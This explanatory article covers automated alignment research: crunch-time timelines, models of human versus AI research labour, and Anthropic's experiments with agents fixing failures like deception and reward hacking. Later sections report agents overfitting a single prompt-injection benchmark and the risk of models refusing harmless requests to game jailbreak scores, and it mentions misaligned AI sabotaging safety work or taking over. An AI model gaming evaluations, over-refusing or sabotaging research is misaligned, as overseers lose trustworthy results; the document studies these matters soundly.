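# Staffing AI labs and governments with safety-minded people for the period of automated alignment research

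## What is the argument for placing safety-minded people before AI does alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to detect when they don't. An alignment researcher might test whether a model hides its mistakes from users, look for a training method that stops this behavior, or examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Some work in universities and nonprofits, and many work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

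Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research themselves. AI systems can now propose ideas, run experiments and analyse results, and using them this way for alignment is called automated alignment research. Some people who worry about AI risk argue that, as a result, the number of human researchers will matter less than who holds the fairly small number of positions from which people direct the AI systems' research, judge the results, and influence what companies and governments do next. They want those positions to go to safety-minded people, meaning people who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously and are willing to act on it at work. They want this to happen early, because the period in which it matters may be short.

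### The plan to use AI to align AI

The staffing argument starts from the labs' existing plans to use AI for safety work. Ajeya Cotra led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing part in safety work as the systems improve. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that such a system could also be an automated alignment researcher.

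Suppose a lab has a model roughly as good as its best researchers and is about to train a better one. The lab sets thousands of copies of the current model to work on tests, training methods and safeguards for the successor. If that goes well, the successor does the same for the next model, and so on.

An obvious objection is that people would be relying on AI systems they do not yet trust to work out how to make such systems trustworthy. Cotra replies partly with a historical example, that cars made new crimes possible but the police got cars too. But Cotra grants that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, would have a reason to do alignment research and biodefence badly, so staff have to check the work. Checking everything would slow the research to human speed, while checking too little may give a misaligned system the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic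 that control techniques, which get useful work out of an AI without assuming it can be trusted, will be enough for early systems.

### Crunch time

Crunch time is the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. Cotra thinks it might last about twelve months by default, because once AI does all or almost all of the research at a leading lab, the speed of human staff no longer limits the lab's progress. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Progress that people expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then take one or two, or even six months. The twelve-month figure is Cotra's judgement about this feedback loop, and nobody has measured it.

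The labs' plan requires a window for automated alignment research that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or so, even if nobody deliberately slows down. If an AI system passed some threshold and became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. To help people see the window coming, Cotra wants labs to regularly publish signs of acceleration, such as the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed.

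AI must also become useful for safety before it becomes uncontrollable, which may not happen if its abilities develop in an unlucky order. For example, AI systems might be excellent at making the next model learn faster but poor at everything else. The lab would then know it had little time but have no AI that could help with safety. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, where AI already helps a great deal. AI seems less likely to help with policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy, because it is harder to train a system on work whose success nobody can quickly recognise.

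Even if both conditions hold, the labs have to follow through, and Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that they put too little of their AI labour into safety. This is partly why Cotra considers twelve months unacceptable and would rather spread the same transition over ten to twenty years, with gradual progress instead of a decade-long pause followed by a jump. Proposals to pace AI development would lengthen the window. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in November 2026 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should sit or who would enforce it.

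### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic accepts that counting lines overstates the gain.

A better guide is the index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It grades research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by this measure Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude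 could do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. The result therefore relies on Claude grading Claude, and the quarter of the work it identifies may not be the most important.

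METR, an outside organisation, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with 80% of the current acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on much of this. The speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not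 yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

For AI progress to double, staff must work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must supply all of the extra, so it must run at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times its old rate. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find over time, which brings Cotra's guess to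 about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra's guess is very uncertain, and it would change a lot if labour counted for more or less than experiments do.

OpenAI describes itself in broadly similar terms. The company reported in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. In November the company rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

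Whether crunch time has begun depends on how it is defined. On a loose definition it probably has, at least at Anthropic. The company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. But Cotra's twelve months start at full or almost full automation, which has not happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. That projection extends a curve that was close to zero in February. However, informed people have recently underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

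### The staffing argument, premise by premise

With that background, the argument for placing people early comes down to five premises.

1. **AI will supply most of the labour in alignment research.** Cotra already expects that funders who now spend mostly on salaries may come to spend mostly on computing power for AI. The test of this premise is what one more human researcher is worth once AI does most of the work.

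2. **People will still have to direct the research, judge it, and influence what institutions do with it.** These are separate jobs, and AI could take over one of them and leave the rest. When Anthropic's agents ran an alignment project in April 2026, for instance, people still chose the problem and the scoring rubric. So one has to ask whether automated alignment researchers need people to direct them, who can judge research that no benchmark can score, what a small safety-minded staff can change inside a company, and which posts in governments and auditing bodies matter.

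3. **Few people can hold those posts.** The work takes technical skill as well as standing in an institution. Cotra remarks, for example, that a law reserving half of a lab's computing power for safety would need regulators with very deep technical knowledge, and that governments do not really have them now. If plenty of suitable people are already in place, recruiting more would add little. This turns on how many people the posts need.

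4. **The right people must be in place before the period is over.** Organisations do not give large decisions to newcomers. Cotra describes how proposals at Open Philanthropy climbed through two to four layers of approval, and doubts that anyone would let a junior employee commit a billion dollars. A person who joins a lab in the tenth month of a twelve-month window may never get to decide anything. Here the question is whether recruiting now fills the posts in time.

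5. **Recruiting now raises the chance that suitable people hold the posts.** Recruits might leave, change their minds, or end up making models more capable, which is why one also has to ask whether staffing AI companies with safety-minded people could do harm.

The first two premises are in some tension, because they require AI to be good enough to do most of the research but not good enough to choose the problems or to know which answers to believe. Anthropic describes its own situation in roughly these terms but adds "for now", and AI may later acquire research judgement too. If that happened quickly, posts that direct and judge research would lose much of their value during the period they are meant for. Posts with influence over institutions might keep their value for longer, since a board or a minister may still want to hear a warning from a person.

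If the window is very short, having people in place is urgent, but someone who starts training today would arrive too late. If it is ten years or more, as Cotra prefers, new recruits would have time to become senior, but there would be less reason to hurry.

### What "trusted" can mean

People who make this argument often say the posts should go to "trusted" people. "Trusted" can mean honest, competent, or trusted by those in charge, and a candidate can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

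An honest person reports what the evidence shows, even when their employer would prefer to hear something else. A competent person can tell a sound alignment result from one that only looks sound. Honesty does not make up for a lack of competence, because an honest reviewer who cannot tell the difference will approve a flawed safety test, and colleagues may then rely on that approval.

People trusted by those in charge get to see internal data, are in the room when a lab chooses whether to deploy a model, and can delay deployment by objecting. METR's staff, for example, saw extensive private data at Anthropic because the company let them in, though it kept the right to redact what they published. Earning this trust can conflict with honesty, because executives may find it easier to trust people who seldom object. A training programme can teach technical skill, and a careful recruiter can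 look for signs of honesty, but a chief executive or minister usually comes to trust someone by working with them for a while, and a year of crunch time leaves little room for that.

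## What is one more human researcher worth once AI does most of the work?

The value of one more human researcher depends on how human and AI research combine. If AI systems do more of the same work that people do, one more person soon adds very little. But if AI systems can only do useful research as fast as people can direct and check it, one more person might add more than before. The AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel separated these two cases in a short 2025 post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

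### Adding and multiplying

Gietelink Oldenziel was responding to the common remark that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time, so work done now is marginal. The remark makes sense under the additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, AI does more, and only the total matters. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks many people who advocate pausing AI development implicitly rely on this model too. Most of them admit that a pause can't last forever, so they seem to assume research will go faster later.

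In the multiplicative model, people become something like supervisors of AI graduate students. Progress depends on how well they direct the AI systems and judge the results, so human understanding multiplies the value of what the AI produces. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that experience a researcher gains today could be worth ten times as much in the critical period, though the post doesn't derive that number.

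Economists would call human and AI work substitutes in the additive model and complements in the multiplicative one. METR researcher Kwa (2026) illustrates substitutes with butter and margarine, and strong complements with left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without extra right ones. Human and AI work are weaker complements in the multiplicative model, where adding AI labour without adding people still helps, but by less and less.

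One commenter on the post doubted that skill at supervising AI would be the bottleneck for long. Someone who wants AI to solve a particular research problem early in crunch time could study that problem now, so that they can supervise the work well later. Or they could work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or having models debate each other. The commenter expects oversight work to help more, because labs will be held back by models that are too dangerous to use, and because better oversight helps with everyone's research problems instead of just one.

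This led to an argument about whether anyone can tell how dangerous a model is to use. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%, and getting a better estimate might take the kind of fundamental research that the replier wanted to deprioritise. They answered that a lab only needs to know whether its safety team is equally worried by two deployment plans. So the plan still depends on the judgement of a few people, even if they no longer supervise the research.

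### A worked example

The numbers below are only illustrative. They start from Cotra's guess to 80,000 Hours that a lab with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. The safety share is the fraction of a company's AI labour and computing power that goes to safety work instead of making models more capable. In this case it would be 0.1%. Suppose 1,000 human safety researchers work alongside this AI labour.

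In the additive model, 1,000 human researchers and AI work equivalent to another 100 produce 1,100 researchers' worth of work. Hiring 100 more people raises total output to 1,200, a 9% increase. Increasing the safety share to 1% instead raises the AI contribution to 1,000 and the total to 2,000, an 82% increase.

In the multiplicative model, output is H^0.3 × L^0.7, where H is the number of human safety researchers and L is the amount of AI safety labour. Raising H by 1% raises output by about 0.3%, and raising L by 1% raises it by about 0.7%. Nobody has measured these exponents for alignment research, and other values would be just as defensible.

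| Change | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more people, at a safety share of 0.1% | 9% more output | 2.9% more output |
| 100 more people, at a safety share of 10% | 0.9% more output | 2.9% more output |
| Safety share raised from 0.1% to 1% | 82% more output | about 5 times the output |

In the additive model, extra human researchers matter only if little AI labour goes to safety. If 0.1% of AI labour goes to safety, people still do ten elevenths of the safety work. If 10% does, people do one eleventh, and adding another hundred of them makes little difference.

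New recruits are worth more in the additive model than in the multiplicative model when the safety share is below about 2.4%, and less when it is above that. In the multiplicative model, the same hundred recruits add 25 times as much output at a share of 10% as at 0.1%, because they have more AI labour to direct. So if that model is right, training more supervisors adds the most when labs follow through on their plans to use AI for safety.

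In both models, raising the safety share can matter more than adding many researchers. Someone who gets a lab to raise its share from 0.1% to 0.2% adds as much as 100 recruits in the additive model. In the multiplicative model, the same change increases output by 62%, which would take about 4,000 more people to match through hiring. Even someone with a 1% chance of causing this change would be worth one researcher in expectation in the additive model and about twenty in the multiplicative one.

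These comparisons favour the person with influence because they start from a tiny share. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% diverts a thousandth of the lab's AI labour, while going from 5% to 10% diverts a twentieth, which a lab in a race would resist much harder. It's also hard to know any lab's starting share because, according to Cotra, the labs' safety plans give no figures for how much AI or human labour will go to safety during crunch time. Whether staff can change the share at all depends on how companies make decisions, which production functions don't model.

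In this model, the doubt about supervising skill is that the exponent on H shrinks over time. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.1 and the exponent on L rose to 0.9, 10% more people would add only 1% to output, and a tenfold increase in the safety share would multiply output by about 8.

### What the models leave out

Both models wrongly assume that researchers are interchangeable and that all work helps. Another commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post described language models as multiplying a user's competence, which can be negative. This person could only get value from a model on subjects they almost knew already, because it usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. A supervisor who can't spot the wrong answers may do worse with 1,000 AI agents than with none, especially if other people then build on the results.

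AI labour also doesn't add up the way human labour does. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but sending it out again doesn't get the higher ones. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional labour, and running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. If alignment research is similar, 100,000 copies of a model are worth much less than 100,000 different researchers, and raising the safety share helps less than the example suggests.

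Progress also depends on compute, the computing power that experiments need. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, close to the equal weights in Cotra's estimate. By this formula, ten times the labour with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress. A lab could therefore assign many AI agents to safety and get disappointing results because it kept its compute for capabilities experiments. Tadepalli also thinks that if Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its AI labour, AI accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration, not the 80% that METR tentatively estimated.

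Finally, some work has to happen in order. A team can't test a safeguard on a model before the model exists, and it can't fix a flaw before a test finds it. If steps like these make up a tenth of a project's time, and take just as long no matter how many agents are available, the project can never go more than ten times faster. This limit matters a lot if crunch time lasts twelve months.

### Which model fits better?

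A direct test would be to give safety teams of different sizes the same amount of AI labour and compare what they produce. Without such a test, the evidence comes mostly from how AI has changed other research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The additive model in effect assumes there are no bottlenecks.

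Anthropic's code output gives some idea of how strongly bottlenecks limit research. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa asks what this implies about research as a whole, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as thinking, writing and communicating. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could only have doubled before more code became useless. It rose eightfold, so the bottleneck isn't strict. But in the simplest model that multiplies the two kinds of work together, each researcher still gets only 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, as much done.

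That result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes than Kwa assumes. It matters more whether the new code is as good as the old. AI may write more lines for the same function, and people may be using it to build things that barely help, like a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 times, and notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate also assumes that AI helps only with code, which is probably too pessimistic. I would not put much weight on the exact number, but if the parts of research are complements, one would expect a large gain in one part to become a much smaller gain overall, as it does here.

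Scientists in other fields report something similar. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. However, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains about five hours.

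The survey is evidence against a purely additive model, but weaker evidence that human judgement is scarce. For many of these scientists the bottleneck is a physical laboratory, whereas most alignment research needs only computers. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can go from hypothesis to result entirely on computers, although they still need computing power and good data. Codreanu still expects people to be needed for validation in the short and medium term. The survey team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy AI users, and didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses.

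OpenAI's usage data give more direct evidence of when people step in. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This is consistent with scientists acting as expert supervisors, though a follow-up could just as well be a request for clarification as a correction.

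### Research taste

For alignment research in particular, the most detailed argument is David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). Africa thinks AI is quickly taking over execution, such as implementing a method from a paper or running an experiment with clear parameters. In March 2026, Africa expected this work to be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months for most alignment tasks, with more open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for a specific capability, following more slowly.

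People will still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which questions matter. For example, many researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. To test for it, someone has to define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. AI can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. Africa guessed that AI would make this kind of work perhaps twice as fast, with no big jump before about September 2027. In three of the five research agendas that Africa considered, researchers said they had not yet found the right precise questions.

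Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation and instead pay for people with research taste (skill at choosing which problems and methods are worth pursuing) and for the tools to make the most of them. In the multiplicative model, H should then measure judgement as well as headcount. Doubling the effectiveness of 1,000 researchers would raise output by 23%, the same as hiring 1,000 more, while hiring another hundred people to implement experiments might add almost nothing.

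The case that human taste will stay valuable is weaker than the case that execution needs less human work. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin, and much of the evidence on strategic judgement is just that nobody has claimed to automate it. Africa also had low confidence in the advice to hire many people with good taste. AI might be able to imitate taste by searching through many options, and better ways to check alignment claims could make formalisation much easier to automate. Africa expected well-specified theoretical work to lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, but AI has already moved quickly in mathematics. By September, Hall said AI had solved several open problems. However, a definition of deception can't be formally checked the way a mathematical proof can.

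The value of one more researcher may also rise before it falls. In Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI first makes research cheaper, so teams take on more work and grow. As AI takes over more of the team's tasks, teams shrink again. Team size peaks at most once in the model, and it may peak early in a field whose work is easy to write down as explicit procedures. If alignment research follows this path, hiring more people could be a good idea this year but a poor one soon after, at least for the work that AI learns to do.

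### Paying for people or for AI

Cotra expects funders to move from salaries to computing power because in a few years AI might be better than most of Open Philanthropy's human grantees. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80% of the foundation's grant money went to salaries. If AI does become better than most grantees, the money would mostly pay for the use of AI models or rent the chips to run them.

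How far a funder should shift spending from salaries to AI depends on how human and AI work combine to produce research. If their contributions simply add together, the funder should spend everything on whichever is cheaper per unit of research. If output is H^0.3 × L^0.7, where H is human work and L is AI work, a funder paying for all of the research would get the most from spending 30% on people and 70% on AI, whatever each costs.

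Cotra proposes moving the money gradually. A foundation could keep testing whether AI can do its grantees' work, track what fraction of its spending goes to AI, and raise that fraction as the systems improve. It might also favour research that AI is good at, such as mathematics, if AI turns out to be strong there. Favouring such research could conflict with Africa's advice, since the problems that most need human taste are the ones where extra spending on AI helps least.

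Money may not be enough to buy AI labour when it matters most. A lab that pulls ahead of its competitors could keep its best models for itself, or charge outsiders very high prices because it would rather use the chips to train the next model. Cotra expects outsiders will probably still be able to buy good models at the start of crunch time, but is much less sure about later. A foundation can protect itself against rising prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, but it would still need a lab's permission to run the latest model, even on its own chips.

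## Do automated alignment researchers need people to direct them?

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that work with little human help. Both times the agents scored better than the human researchers in the comparison. In April, agents did better when people pointed them in different directions, but in August, detailed human ideas made no difference. The kind of direction people gave explains most of this disagreement.

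### Weak models teaching strong ones

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the open problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a problem people may face later, supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer. The teacher is a small model that makes many mistakes, and a student that copies it faithfully copies the mistakes too. The aim is to find a training method that lets the student do better than its teacher. Wen and colleagues measured this with "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

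PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% recovers 15 of those 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

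Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including computing power. The agents worked in separate workspaces but shared code and posted findings to a common forum. A server scored every attempt, with no limit on submissions.

Many of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then more gently on all of them (PGR 0.68). Another kept only the labels that matched how the student already grouped the examples (0.75). The authors had expected many of the directions that worked to fail, but they could still understand the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them.

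The comparison with people is uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. *Takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run the same number of experiments. That may well be right, but people can't run that many in five days. The agents' advantage could therefore come mostly from the number of experiments they ran. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste.

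Wen and colleagues also tried two of the agents' methods on tasks that the agents had not optimised for. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, which is still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

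A test on a real product went less well. The researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect this was because they tried only one simple way of getting the model to compare replies. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets. For now, the 0.97 is a result for two small models, though a single attempt with one method doesn't prove that the ideas fail at scale.

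### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

The August study came closer to what labs do when they prepare a model for release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents retrain models to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception (saying under pressure what the model knows is false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). They first published the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the later version they dropped "reliably" and limited the title to "well-characterized" failures, and they now write that the methods "largely" preserve the models' other abilities.

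For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the existing research. Each research agent then repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score. Each team could work for up to 48 hours. The rules banned agents from training the small model on a stronger model's answers or on test data, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

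Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on the three benchmarks scores 43%. One that closes 90% on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing only part of the problem.

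The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose and could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). The agents had been working to raise these scores, so the researchers also ran other tests. They had kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades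 the response. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. All had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI to search for papers and write the idea up, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

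The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Failure | Human ideas | Gap closed by best AI method | Hours for agents to beat best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
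| Power seeking | 1 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 96% | 0.0 |

The agents had little to beat on three of the seven failures. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the only one for power seeking failed the check on general abilities. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Their lead could still be large, as on jailbreaks, where they closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

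The agents were also cheap. At the study's rates of $150 an hour for a researcher and $4 an hour for an agent, a human idea cost up to $1,200, while five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips they trained on.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each person submitted a written plan, whereas the agents got a score after every attempt. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

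On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method were basically nearly the same. Both trained the model towards its own honest answers, so that pressure from a user would not change what it said. This suggests that the agents won mainly because they could keep adjusting their method. The paper interprets the results as a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

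In a more encouraging test on a large model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, both figures come from Petri audits, whose scores the agent was trying to improve, and they cover only the same ten failures.

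### Vague directions and detailed ideas

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent got a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight than others. The other team got none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, but they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

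The researchers kept the directions deliberately vague, and more detail seemed to make the agents do worse. When the researchers had Claude produce a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress, partly because many of the ideas sounded good but did not work. The agents also did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test before committing to a full experiment. The researchers saw both effects in development runs and did not check them at full scale.

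In August, people gave the agents complete methods instead. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the 30 human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. An agent with a human idea had to implement it faithfully before improving on it, but could drop it after a fair try if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

The researchers also tested whether several human ideas would work better than one. For jailbreaks, they compared teams of five agents that started with no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea widened the search at first, to the equivalent of about 3.7 equally used types of method, compared with 2.8 for a shared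 idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and in the second half of the runs all the teams were using little more than one type.

These results are compatible with April's. In April, people told the nine agents where to look, which stopped them from all doing the same thing. In August, people told the agents what to do, but the agents already had plenty to try because they had read a survey of earlier research. In one test on sycophancy, removing this survey cut the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Human ideas therefore still mattered, but both groups got them from published papers. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison tests who should set the starting direction, not whether human ideas help.

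The studies also involved different problems. The failures in the August study have well-known remedies, and on sycophancy 98% of the agents' proposals used versions of one published technique. If a good approach already exists, agents lose little by all working on it, and in the August study, teams with more varied ideas did no better. Weak-to-strong supervision has no standard solution, so trying varied approaches was probably more useful there. Claude Opus 4.8 may also need less guidance than Opus 4.6 did, but nobody can tell from these experiments because each used only one of the two models for its research agents.

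The April result comes from one problem and one team of each kind. It also doesn't show that a person has to write the directions, since a model could probably produce a list as vague as the researchers'. The August result comes from more runs, although only one to seven of each kind per failure. It is fairly good evidence that a lab doesn't need experienced people to supply the first idea for fixing a failure it can already measure. In the multiplicative model from earlier, one more person doing this job would add very little.

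A broad instruction from a person can still change what the agents find. In one pair of runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The winning method for power seeking then did much better in Petri audits, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

Neither experiment tested whether agents can choose a worthwhile problem. People had fixed the problem, the models and the score before the agents started.

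### Designing the test

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which measure whether an idea worked. If agents try hundreds of methods, they will probably find any weakness in the evaluation.

In one run of the August study, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, and saw scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third. The agents had raised the score they were shown with a method that was close to useless.

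A model can score well on resisting jailbreaks by refusing almost everything, so the researchers also checked whether it still answered harmless requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 29%. Without the check, the agents would have had a strong incentive to make the model refuse harmless requests too.

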